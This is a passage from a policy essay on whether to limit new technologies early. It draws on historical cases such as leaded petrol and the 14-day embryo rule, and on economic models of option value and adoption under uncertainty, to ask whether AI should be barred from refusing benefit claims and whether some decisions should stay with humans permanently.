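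This was the ideal time to ban leaded petrol. It had been on the market for only two years, sales had already stopped, and blending alcohol into petrol also prevented knocking, though no company could control alcohol as it could a patented additive. But after several months of study, a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The committee recommended further research, which the government largely left to the industry and to scientists like Kehoe, whose safe limit for lead turned out to be wrong.

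In Collingridge's account of the car, people learned of the harm too late. With leaded petrol, they had a serious warning early but no proof that small doses were harmful. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson observes that the hardest environmental disputes tend to involve a newly identified way of causing harm, including harm from amounts that people had thought safe. Scientists then disagree sincerely, and companies with money at stake add to the disagreement. Leaded petrol fits this description closely, though Parson doesn't discuss it.

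American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973. From 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins these converters, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, roughly in step with the amount refiners used. The United States completed its ban in 1996, and Britain ended general sales in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

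Control of leaded gasoline was slow, as Collingridge would have expected, but not especially expensive. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that its largest cut in the lead allowed in gasoline would cost about $600 million the next year and bring benefits more than ten times as large. The greatest harm by far was the damage to people's health, especially children's, while governments waited.

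### Why only one limit changed quickly

| Case | What people knew at the time | Who wanted the activity | Who could change the rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research, 1979–1990 | How early embryos develop, but not how to grow them for 14 days | Few scientists, until it became possible | In Britain, Parliament | The limit held, and advisers now favour 28 or 30 days |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975–1976 | Little about the risks | Many scientists and soon companies | The NIH | Strict rules, relaxed from 1978 as evidence came in |
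| Blinding lasers, 1995 | The injury, but not how armies would use the weapons | Some armed forces | The member states together | The ban has held without much of a test |
| Leaded petrol, from 1925 | That lead is poisonous, but not the effect of small doses | Car, oil and chemical companies | Each country's government | Decades of use, then a phase-out lasting until 2021 |

A clear line makes a limit easier to obey and enforce. The 14-day rule has the clearest line of the four, and scientists have respected it even where no law required them to. But a clear line may also make a limit harder to revise, because people notice if it moves.

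Two of the three early limits also had few opponents at first, so their survival is weak evidence that they were wise. Lawmakers could have set the embryo limit at 10 or 20 days, and it would have lasted about as well until 2016.

The recombinant DNA rules had many opponents, and changed fastest because an expert body could revise them by itself. The NIH took two and a half years, while British advisers have spent ten years getting to the point where Parliament might consider changing the limit on embryo research. Some of that delay is deliberate, because people who object to embryo research accepted it partly in return for a limit that scientists could not change. The delay has been of a worse kind in the Netherlands, which has banned creating embryos for research since 2002. Lawmakers called the ban temporary but never lifted it, and the lower house voted to do so only recently.

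People accept a limit more easily when they have a substitute. Refiners could sell unleaded petrol, and armies had other weapons. Biologists had no real substitute for recombinant DNA, so a long ban would have met fierce resistance, and precautions were a better choice.

Perhaps the most important difference is the kind of question each limit left open. It was a factual question whether engineered bacteria could escape and spread disease, and experiments under precautions could answer it, but no experiment can show what respect people owe to an embryo on day 20. The Dutch Health Council found no clear threshold in an embryo's moral status until late in its development, and offered 28 days as a practical limit. Growing embryos for longer would show whether the research is useful, but scientists aren't allowed to do it until the law changes. As Smajdor complains, lawmakers therefore have to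 rely on forecasts of the benefits.

Limits on AI authority raise both kinds of question. If lawmakers allow only humans to refuse disability claims because AI makes too many mistakes, they can follow the NIH's example by letting an office test the AI under safeguards and relaxing the limit if it does well. If they believe that a disabled person deserves a human decision, error rates will not settle the matter, and they should expect a slow public argument like the one Britain is having about embryos.

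### How far do these cases resemble AI?

AI has far more uses than any of these technologies. A ban on blinding lasers left armies with their other lasers, but a ban on AI in benefits offices would also remove the tools that find a missing page in a file. Parson warns that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Reserving a single decision for people avoids some of this trouble. "Only a person may refuse a claim" sounds as clear as the 14-day limit on embryo research, but it is harder to check. An inspector can find an embryo's age in the laboratory's records, while no record shows whether an examiner thought about a claim before signing.

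AI is also already commercially valuable. The embryo limit had 26 years to become normal before anybody wanted to exceed it. A limit on AI refusals would affect suppliers and health insurers immediately, so its politics would be closer to those of leaded petrol. The NIH could threaten to withhold money from scientists who disobeyed it, but the largest AI companies do not depend on public grants. Benefits offices do depend on public money, so a government has about as much power over its own offices as the NIH had over laboratories.

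Speed is a more serious problem. If a regulator took two and a half years to revise a limit on AI, as the NIH did with its guidelines, its original evidence would come from systems that offices had since replaced. At Anthropic, for example, AI's share of research work rose sharply within six months. A regulator could keep up only by repeating the same tests on each new system, rather than holding a single large inquiry. Speed matters less for limits that rest on legitimacy.

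The polygraph may be a closer comparison than any of the four cases, because it is a machine for judging people. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how American courts kept it out of trials after a judge rejected its results in a murder case in 1922. Courts then required scientific evidence to rest on methods that scientists generally accepted. But by the early 1980s, employers outside the federal government were giving job applicants and staff more than a million polygraph tests a year, and Congress did not bar most private employers from using them until 1988. Similarly, if a government stops its own offices from letting AI refuse benefits, private insurers, landlords and employers may continue to use AI to turn people down.

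These are also famous cases, and people tend to remember limits that make a good story. Two cases that are mentioned less often make early limits look a good deal less successful. In 1899, governments meeting in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The ban lapsed, France and Germany stayed out of its renewal in 1907, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War. An early limit can also be too strict. From 1865, British law required somebody to walk ahead of every mechanical road vehicle, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896.

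Even a longer list would leave out most of the harm done by unnecessary limits, because nobody writes the history of a useful product that a rule prevented. It would also leave out technologies that people worried about, never restricted, and then found harmless. To estimate how often early limits work, researchers would have to take every limit one legislature adopted in a given decade, including the obscure ones, and follow each to the present. Four well-known cases can show how a limit succeeds or fails, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how likely the next one is to succeed.

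## When is it better to limit first and learn later?

A government deciding whether AI may refuse disability claims must choose before historians have a better sample of cases in which limits were set early. Economists have modeled the same choice, in which someone must decide how widely to use a technology before knowing whether it is harmful. They cannot get the chance of harm from these models, but the models do show how much the best policy depends on whether a mistake can be undone and on whether people learn about harm by using the technology or simply by letting time pass.

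### The value of keeping a choice open

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land that nobody could later restore. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. The dam is worth 10 if the government builds it now and 9 if it builds next year. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and researchers will know which within a year. If the government had to decide now, it should build, because the valley is worth only 8 on average. If it can wait, it will get 9 from the dam or 16 from the valley, whichever the research favors. Waiting is therefore worth 12.5 on average, 2.5 more than building now, because it keeps the choice open until the government knows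 the valley's value.

This gain is called option value. It doesn't depend on fear of risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages. But if the researchers learned nothing during the year, the gain would disappear. Waiting would be worth at most 9, and the government should have built at once.

*Metis AI* (2026) warns that ordinary expected-value calculations leave out option value because they treat a decision as a single sum instead of a commitment that unfolds over time. A benefits office would make this mistake if it compared an AI's average savings with its average errors and ignored the chance that it might be unable to reverse its decision to use the AI.

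*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A disabled person with no income is in roughly that position, and a government that keeps its options open does little to help them.

### Learning by doing

In Arrow and Fisher's example, people learn what the valley is worth whether or not anybody builds a dam. AI may be different, because some harms appear only once people use it. The economist Joshua Gans builds a simple model of this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), in which a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods.

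Using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit *b*. If AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. At the start the planner knows only the probability of harm, *m*. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, from zero with no use to one with full use.

Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and a gain or loss in the second period counts 0.9 times as much as one in the first. If nobody could learn anything, AI would be worth using whenever *m* was below 1/4.

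When the planner can withdraw AI after the first period, learning makes a bolder policy worthwhile. Full use is worth *b* − *md* in the first period. The planner keeps AI in the second period only if it has proved harmless, so that period is worth 0.9(1 − *m*)*b*. The total is positive if *m* is below 1.9*b*/(*d* + 0.9*b*), or about 0.39. Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in that denominator, which would make the limit 0.61, but the payoff in the same proof gives a plus.

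So a planner who thinks there is a 30% chance of harm should still use AI everywhere. The planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second, because there is a 70% chance that AI turns out to be harmless.

The answer changes if nobody can withdraw AI from the places that have adopted it. Let *x* be the share that uses AI in the first period, and suppose the planner extends it to everyone in the second unless harm has appeared. The total payoff is then:

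(*x* + 0.9)(*b* − *md*) + 0.9*m*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The first term is the payoff the planner would expect without learning. The second is the value of learning, which is zero if nobody uses AI, because nobody discovers the harm, and also zero if everybody uses it, because the discovery comes too late to protect anyone. The table shows the best share for different chances of harm. The figures for irreversible use come from maximising this payoff directly, because the draft's solution contains algebra mistakes.

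| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period share if use is reversible | Best first-period share if use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All |
| 20% | All | About 69% |
| 27% | All | About 45% |
| 30% | All | None |
| 40% | None | None |

At 27%, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good, but should still let nearly half the economy use it to find out whether it does. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of the paper, says this turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is too strong for irreversible uses, where Gans finds that an optimistic planner should slow down, as Arrow and Fisher would expect.

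The model also undervalues small trials. In it, a trial in 10% of offices has only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful AI, but a sample that size can be much more likely to reveal common errors. If examiners are wrong in 10% of refusals and an AI in 12%, rechecking 1,000 of the AI's refusals has about an even chance of showing the difference clearly. In the irreversible case with a 20% chance of harm, a 10% trial with a 50% chance of detection is worth 0.44. The 69% rollout that is optimal under Gans's assumption is worth 0.43 and exposes almost seven times as many people.

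Gans's assumption fits rare disasters better. If an AI makes one catastrophic error in every 100,000 claims, a trial of 1,000 claims will probably miss it. In a 2024 commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself recommends small experiments that look for harm while people can still limit the damage.

Making harm less severe can also justify earlier use. If an office paid claimants a basic income during appeals and this cut *d* from 4 to 2, reversible use would be worthwhile up to a 66% chance of harm, instead of 39%. The payments would also make learning less valuable, because there would be less damage to avoid. At a 20% chance of harm, what the planner learns from full use is worth 0.54 when *d* is 4 and 0.18 when *d* is 2. Gans therefore treats protection against harm and fast adoption for the sake of learning as partial substitutes.

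A government could also let firms go ahead and make them pay for any damage. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds, in a separate model, that liability after the fact often works better than a ban, because firms take possible harm into account without losing the chance to learn. Liability suits a private insurer better than a public office, because the insurer's owners lose money when it compensates people, whereas taxpayers cover the office's mistakes.

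### Learning by waiting

In the best-known model of slow adoption, from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), people learn about a new technology's dangers even if they do nothing. The economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

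Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the risk, even if only a few sectors have adopted the technology. The planner should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. Half the sectors that have switched to the new technology will be unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

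If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement lengthens the wait in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that the damage exceeds the benefit. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

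The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their results. Part of the delay occurs because the two technologies start out equally good in the example, so there is little to gain from switching at first. The model also adds up benefits over an endless future as if one household received them all, but a person whose claim is waiting today won't be around to benefit from a safer economy's output in 60 years.

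Acemoglu and Lensman's proposals for regulation are closer to a reserved list. Firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector. A simpler policy bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allows it in the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some policy of this kind always improves on having no regulation, provided firms ignore part of the harm. They add that governments should update such rules as AI becomes more capable and people learn more about the risks.

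Gans adds this kind of learning, which he calls "lab learning", to his model, and the advice changes sharply. The example again has irreversible use and a 20% chance of harm, but now a period of research has a 50% chance of exposing a harmful AI whether or not anyone uses it. Using AI nowhere in the first period is then worth 0.45, compared with 0.38 for using it everywhere. Waiting is better if the research has more than about a 37% chance of exposing the harm. With learning by doing, the same planner should have begun by using AI in 69% of the economy.

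A benefits office can learn about an AI by running it alongside its examiners without using its decisions, or by letting it decide real claims. The second approach also shows how claimants and staff react. Gans makes a similar point about schools, where AI might make assessment harder at first but later give pupils new ways to learn. A laboratory test could detect the immediate effect but miss how people adapt.

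The office should therefore start with silent running, then delegate real decisions only in as many places as it needs to answer the remaining questions. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a general version of this approach. The regulator either releases an AI system immediately or first puts it through a restricted trial and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone cannot do as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

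Results from early tests go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to pause AI development for safety research. A later pause can be more productive because researchers have better models to work with and their findings have less time to become obsolete, but it leaves people unprotected in the meantime. In one of the paper's examples, the best starting date for the pause stayed the same even when research productivity tripled over the period.

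An office that lets only humans refuse claims has an easier choice, because claimants are already protected from the AI while the office waits. It can put off an expensive test until the version it would use is available. The delay still has a downside if the AI would have been better than the examiners.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Most of these models contain one kind of learning or the other. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, which nobody can later scale back down. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The regulator learns too, but may know less than the firm. The firm may also gain more from success than the rest of society, or suffer less from failure.

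Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps how far the firm may go, then adjusts later caps as it learns more. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax or penalty. For example, a government might let AI make up to 5% of refusals this year and choose next year's cap after rechecking those refusals.

The first theorem concerns the worst case. A regulator often does not know what a firm will discover, when, or exactly what the firm wants. Across all the possibilities the model allows, no other policy guarantees society a better result than the adaptive speed limit.

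If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, so it sets the cap at the level it would have chosen. A firm that knows more might stop below the cap. But the firm worries less about harm than society does, so news bad enough to stop the firm would also have made society want to stop. The firm's extra knowledge can therefore only improve on the result the regulator could guarantee alone. A tax below the cap would interfere with this by giving the firm other reasons to stop or continue.

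The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would be at least as good in every case it still considers possible, and better in some. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that offers the best guarantee.

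Policies can fail this test in several ways. A firm may change its behaviour now to influence the rules it will face later. The regulator may learn that the danger its policy was designed to prevent isn't real, or may no longer want to carry out a threat once the technology has spread. Suppose a government promises to ban AI refusals for ten years, and after four years the evidence shows that the AI is better than the examiners. Ministers will want to break the promise, and suppliers who expect this will prepare for an early end to the ban.

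An adaptive cap avoids the problem because, at the start of each period, it sets the limit the regulator would choose anyway, given what it knows. The regulator therefore needs no constitution or treaty to force it to follow through.

The theorem assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. A real minister might raise the cap because suppliers have lobbied for it, or because the savings are already in the budget. The power to commit would then be useful for protecting the limit from the minister. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

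Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a hard limit matters even when nothing has gone wrong. Each month without problems can make a firm a little more optimistic, always enough for it to continue but never enough to convince a regulator with the same information. A tax may not stop the firm, but a hard cap does because it applies however confident the firm has become.

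It is surprising, then, that *Technology Speed Limits* treats the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight. It argues that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that scaling them up has taught people a great deal. That may be right, but a record without a disaster would also encourage the slow growth of optimism that worried Koh and Sanguanmoo in 2024.

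### When the limit itself is hard to lift

These models allow that adopting AI may be irreversible, but they assume that a government can lift a limit whenever it likes. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, a preserved valley can always be flooded later. A limit that reserves decisions for humans may be harder to lift, especially if it is entrenched in law.

A small extension of Gans's example covers both kinds of entrenchment. Suppose everybody knows after one period whether delegating refusals to AI is harmful. Let *w* be the chance that the government manages to withdraw a harmful delegation, and *r* the chance that it manages to lift a needless limit.

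If the government delegates and the AI is harmful, it loses *d* − *b* in the first period. It loses the same again in the second if it fails to withdraw. If it reserves the decision and the AI would have been harmless, it gives up *b* in the first period, and again in the second if it fails to lift the limit. The government should reserve first if:

*m*(*d* − *b*)(1 + 0.9(1 − *w*)) > (1 − *m*)*b*(1 + 0.9(1 − *r*))

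Suppose the chance of harm is 20% and delegation is hard to withdraw (*w* = 0.1). If the limit is easy to lift (*r* = 0.9), the left side is 1.09 and the right side is 0.87, so the government should reserve first. If the limit is as hard to lift as the delegation is to withdraw (*r* = 0.1), the right side rises to 1.45, so the government should delegate. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, and the decision changes only because the government wrote the limit in a way that makes it harder to lift.

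The next table gives the chance of harm above which reserving first is better.

| | Limit easy to lift (*r* = 0.9) | Limit hard to lift (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation easy to withdraw (*w* = 0.9) | 25% | 36% |
| Delegation hard to withdraw (*w* = 0.1) | 17% | 25% |

When *w* and *r* are equal, the two kinds of entrenchment cancel out and the answer is the same as if nobody could learn anything. Someone who argues for an early limit because AI is hard to withdraw therefore also has to show that the limit would be easier to lift.

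The numbers for *w* and *r* are invented, but an office can learn something about its own. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) describes a hospital whose oversight committee can order staff to stop using an AI but has no safe way to run the service without it, and contrasts this with a case where the authority to stop is missing. An office needs both the authority and the fallback, so *w* can be no higher than the lower of its chances of having each. The legal form of the limit strongly affects *r*. Over time, *w* probably falls as examiners leave, and *r* probably falls as people come to see the limit as a right.

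The same calculation gives a value for readiness, which Croy thought nobody could estimate without some prediction of the harm. If an office has delegated refusals, raising *w* from 0.1 to 0.9 saves it 0.43 on average, or 43% of the AI's value in one period, so it could reasonably spend up to that much on keeping experienced examiners. Croy would still be right that the figure depends on *m*. At a 2% chance of harm, readiness is worth only a tenth as much.

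The calculation so far assumes that people will learn whether the AI is harmful with or without a ban, but a ban can prevent them from getting the evidence that would justify lifting it. Suppose lawmakers will lift the ban only if they have evidence that the AI is harmless, and they have a 50% chance of getting that evidence while the ban is in force. An *r* of 0.9 then falls to 0.45. The loss from reserving rises from 0.87 to 1.20, which is more than the 1.09 it prevents, so the government should delegate.

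In this example, reserving first is better only if the chance of getting the evidence is above about two thirds. A law that reserves refusals for humans should therefore explicitly allow offices to test AI on real files, and pay for the tests. A ban that also stops an office from running the AI silently is much harder to justify, unless its supporters believe no evidence should ever lift it.

### Where the calculations stop helping

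All these models require a probability of harm, and for some risks nobody has a good estimate. *Robust Technology Regulation* cites a survey of experts and forecasters on the most extreme AI risks, in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. One person might put *m* at 0.3% and another at 30%, and with the numbers used here, the first should delegate and the second should usually reserve. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee holds even if the regulator doesn't know what a firm will learn, but the regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful. Collingridge's decision under ignorance is harder still, because people may not have thought of the harm at all.

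A benefits office faces a smaller problem, and it can try a range of values for any quantity it cannot estimate. If limiting first is better at every plausible value, the office doesn't need to know the exact probability.

The arithmetic is also harder to apply to catastrophes. If *d* is a thousand times *b* and both mistakes are equally hard to correct, a 0.1% chance of harm is enough to justify a limit. If *d* is the end of humanity, people disagree about whether any number makes sense. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society cares only about averages, and acknowledge that its attitude to risk can greatly change the answer. *Metis AI* cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 for giving extra weight to the worst outcomes when they cannot be undone. This seems reasonable for authority over nuclear weapons, but applying it to everything would block almost any delegation, since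 somebody can usually imagine how a minor decision could lead to disaster.

Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose an AI pays 10,000 claimants a week sooner but wrongly leaves 20 people without an income for a year. An economist could value both effects and find that the benefits are larger. But the 20 did not agree to lose their income so that others could be paid sooner, and they may all have the same unusual illness that the AI handles badly. A limit that protects them could be justified even if it lowers the total benefit.

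The models also assume that people will recognise harm when they see it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) questions this for choices that change the people who make them. It draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what a person values, so better predictions cannot settle beforehand whether to have them. The paper is mainly about individuals, but a society could have the same difficulty. After 20 years of machine refusals, claimants might be content because the system is good, or because they no longer expect anyone to listen.

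Some people think claimants are owed a human decision, however accurate the machine is. On their view, delegation causes harm as soon as it begins. Waiting to set a limit has option value only if new knowledge might change the decision about the limit. If no finding about the AI could change their minds, they gain nothing by waiting.

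## Should any decisions be reserved to humans permanently now?

People who think a decision should stay with humans however good AI becomes may want to make that limit permanent. No law is truly permanent, but some come close. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amending the principle that the state must respect human dignity, so even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully remove it. A country could protect a short list of decisions reserved for humans in the same way.

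### Reasons to fix a limit now

Humans still have the power to reserve decisions to themselves, because people cast every vote in every legislature and governments need people to staff their offices and armies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will weaken this dependence, voters may never again be in such a strong position to insist on a limit. A limit set by an ordinary rule might not outlast the next election. President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the rules Kolt and colleagues compare for adaptability, lasted from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

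People may also agree on fairer terms early on. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree more easily on a constitutional rule while they don't know whether it will help or hurt them. Two countries that cannot tell which of them will lead in military AI both have a reason to limit it, since either could end up weaker. This argument would have been stronger ten years ago. Suppliers of claims software now know that a ban on AI refusing claims would cost them sales, and the countries with the most advanced weapons know they are ahead.

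A binding promise can protect people from later temptation. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called this precommitment and made the idea famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. When he begs them to untie him, they pull the ropes tighter. A parliament that expects a future finance minister to be tempted by the savings from AI refusals could bind that minister now.

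Elster later doubted that the idea carries over to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he took up a criticism from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. A majority that writes a constitution binds its opponents and people not yet born. Ulysses's crew could not hear the song, whereas the judges who enforce a constitution live in the same society as everyone else. And people often write constitutions during a crisis, when their own passions may be as strong as those they are guarding against.

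Ulysses had another advantage over lawmakers: he knew exactly what the temptation would be, so the crew could safely ignore anything he said near the island. A minister in 2040 who wants to let AI refuse claims may have given in to lobbyists, or may have learned that AI makes half as many mistakes as examiners. A permanent rule would block the minister in either case. The crew also untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the island, so his precommitment was temporary.

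### The non-delegable core

None of these arguments shows which decisions belong on a permanent list. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* proposes a non-delegable core of governing decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. It requires a human to be present in the act of making these decisions, not just to supervise from a distance or review the result afterwards.

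The paper argues that authority over people is legitimate only if somebody bears responsibility for it and others can punish, remove or overrule that person. An AI can keep a log and explain its output, but it cannot bear responsibility, however accurate it is. The paper leaves open whether humans judge better. It also warns that better AI makes the problem worse, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

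The paper answers three objections. The first is that people wrote the rules the AI follows, so its decisions are really theirs. The paper replies that nobody could write adequate rules in advance for the decisions in question. The second is that another AI could check the one making the decisions, but this would still not make a person responsible for them. The third is that an AI may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect. The paper accepts this, but says it improves what the system does without making anyone answerable for it.

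These replies show that a person must answer for a refusal, but they are less convincing that a person must make the decision. The same paper describes how ministers traditionally answered to parliament for every decision made under their authority, most of which they never saw. A named official could perhaps answer for an AI's refusals in the same way, and lose their job if the refusals went badly wrong. In the paper's own example, Robodebt, ministers and senior officials were in charge throughout, yet it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable, so putting humans in charge doesn't guarantee accountability.

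A better version of the argument starts from what a state owes the people it coerces. Someone facing prison can reasonably want to be judged by a person who has heard the case, could decide otherwise and lives under the same law. More accurate software would not satisfy that wish, so improvements in AI's abilities don't weaken the argument. Technology can still weaken it by changing what people value.

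The four criteria vary in how well they would work as permanent law.

Coercive power is the most persuasive criterion for reserving decisions to humans in grave cases such as imprisonment. Read literally, though, it also covers speed camera fines and automatic fines for late tax returns, and few people think a human must decide each of those.

For fundamental rights, the paper relies on existing constitutional traditions and includes only those rights whose violation cannot be adequately remedied afterwards. Countries disagree about which rights are fundamental; South Africa's constitution, unlike the American one, includes a right of access to housing. The criterion also doesn't distinguish granting from refusing, though a refugee whom a machine sends back has much more to complain about than one who receives asylum from it.

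A rule that reserves every decision with irreversible consequences to humans would be too broad, because most decisions have some, and so does delay. When a power grid is about to fail, automatic equipment cuts off whole districts within seconds to stop the blackout from spreading. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home could die, but waiting for a human to decide would put more people at risk.

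The need for moral judgment is the weakest basis for a permanent rule. It made sense when programs could only follow rules written in advance, but current AI models can reason about cases nobody foresaw. A defender could reply that an AI still cannot be held accountable for its judgment. That may be true, but then accountability is the reason for the rule, and the need for moral judgment adds little.

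The paper leaves the exact boundary in areas such as welfare and criminal justice for later research. That is reasonable in a paper but awkward in a constitution, because judges would have to decide cases using its wording. Caputo suggests marking some matters as non-delegable, possibly including the rules for autonomous military AI, and draws on the American rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for breaking that rule since the 1930s, so a permanent limit written in general terms can evidently last a long time if judges rarely enforce it.

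A permanent list of decisions reserved to humans would be more usable if it included only those that are coercive, grave and hard to undo, such as killing someone, imprisoning someone for years or permanently removing a child from its parents. This would exclude most benefit refusals, since an office can usually pay what it owes later, though Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that repayment does not always repair the harm.

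### May one generation bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to make permanent laws. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it during their lives but may not burden those who come after. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". He thought the power to repeal laws was no substitute for an expiry date, because factions and private interests could block a repeal that most people wanted.

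Madison replied the following February that a constitution which kept expiring would lose the respect people give old institutions, and might leave the country without a government between one constitution and the next. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end. The dead leave improvements behind, so the living may fairly owe something in return. Madison also argued that people consent to an old law by leaving it in place. If such consent did not count, even majority rule would collapse, because every newcomer to a society would first have to agree to it.

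Madison's reply is convincing for laws that a majority can repeal, but much less so for a permanent limit on AI, because silence is a sign of consent only when people could have changed the law by speaking up.

Jefferson's principle also counts against careless delegation. A government that hands refusals to AI and lets its examiners go has bound its successors without passing any permanent law. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* cites Collingridge in making this point, arguing that an AI system built into public services can leave later citizens with arrangements they never chose and cannot easily reverse. The paper concludes that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents people from contesting it later. This conclusion fits rather badly with a core of decisions that nobody may ever delegate. The best defence of such a core is that it leaves future people in charge of the decisions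 themselves, but it also stops them from delegating those decisions, which they may have good reasons to want to do.

One good reason not to reserve a decision to humans would be that people are suffering under the worse decisions humans make. Caputo mentions research suggesting that algorithms could improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail hearings, which are as coercive as almost anything a state does. In that research, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could jail about 40% fewer defendants before trial than New York judges did, without any increase in crime. If judges kept the final decision and used the algorithm only as advice, much of the gain might disappear. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that when Kentucky required judges to consider algorithmic risk scores, releases rose only slightly, and the rise faded as judges went back to their old habits.

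The harm from a needless ban also grows with time. Suppose examiners wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year money they are owed, and an AI would wrongly refuse 400. A ten-year ban would leave 6,000 more people without that money, and a fifty-year ban would leave 30,000 more.

Lawmakers and experts are both poor at predicting what AI will do well. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve the problems in the FrontierMath test for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved more than a quarter of them, up from 2% for earlier models.

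Today's lawmakers may also be wrong about what is right. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Its supporters, too, wanted to protect a settlement from future majorities. Jefferson allowed one exception to his principle, writing in 1824 that nothing was unchangeable except "the inherent and unalienable rights of man". He kept people enslaved until he died two years later, so a law that permanently fixed his idea of whose rights counted would have been terrible.

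### What writers on lock-in advise

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses these risks on a much longer timescale in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares a society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape in many ways until it cools. He worries that advanced AI could let whichever values happen to prevail at a critical moment stay in force indefinitely, so he wants societies to put off irreversible choices until people have had time to reflect. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord recommends a similar period of reflection once humanity has brought the risk of its own extinction under control.

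In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how values could last that long. Institutions drift today because their founders die and successors disagree about what the founders meant. An AI could store the founders' aims digitally, use error correction to prevent copying mistakes, and apply the same aims to new cases for as long as the institution could defend itself. They think such an institution could remain stable for millions of years or more, but they do not claim this would be good.

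A permanent list of decisions reserved to humans could be more dangerous if AI enforces it than if human judges do. When human judges enforce the list, people can reinterpret it, ignore it or replace the whole constitution, as they have done with many supposedly permanent laws. They might be unable to do any of this if AI enforces it. A society that wants a permanent list should therefore have humans enforce it, even though this makes the list less secure.

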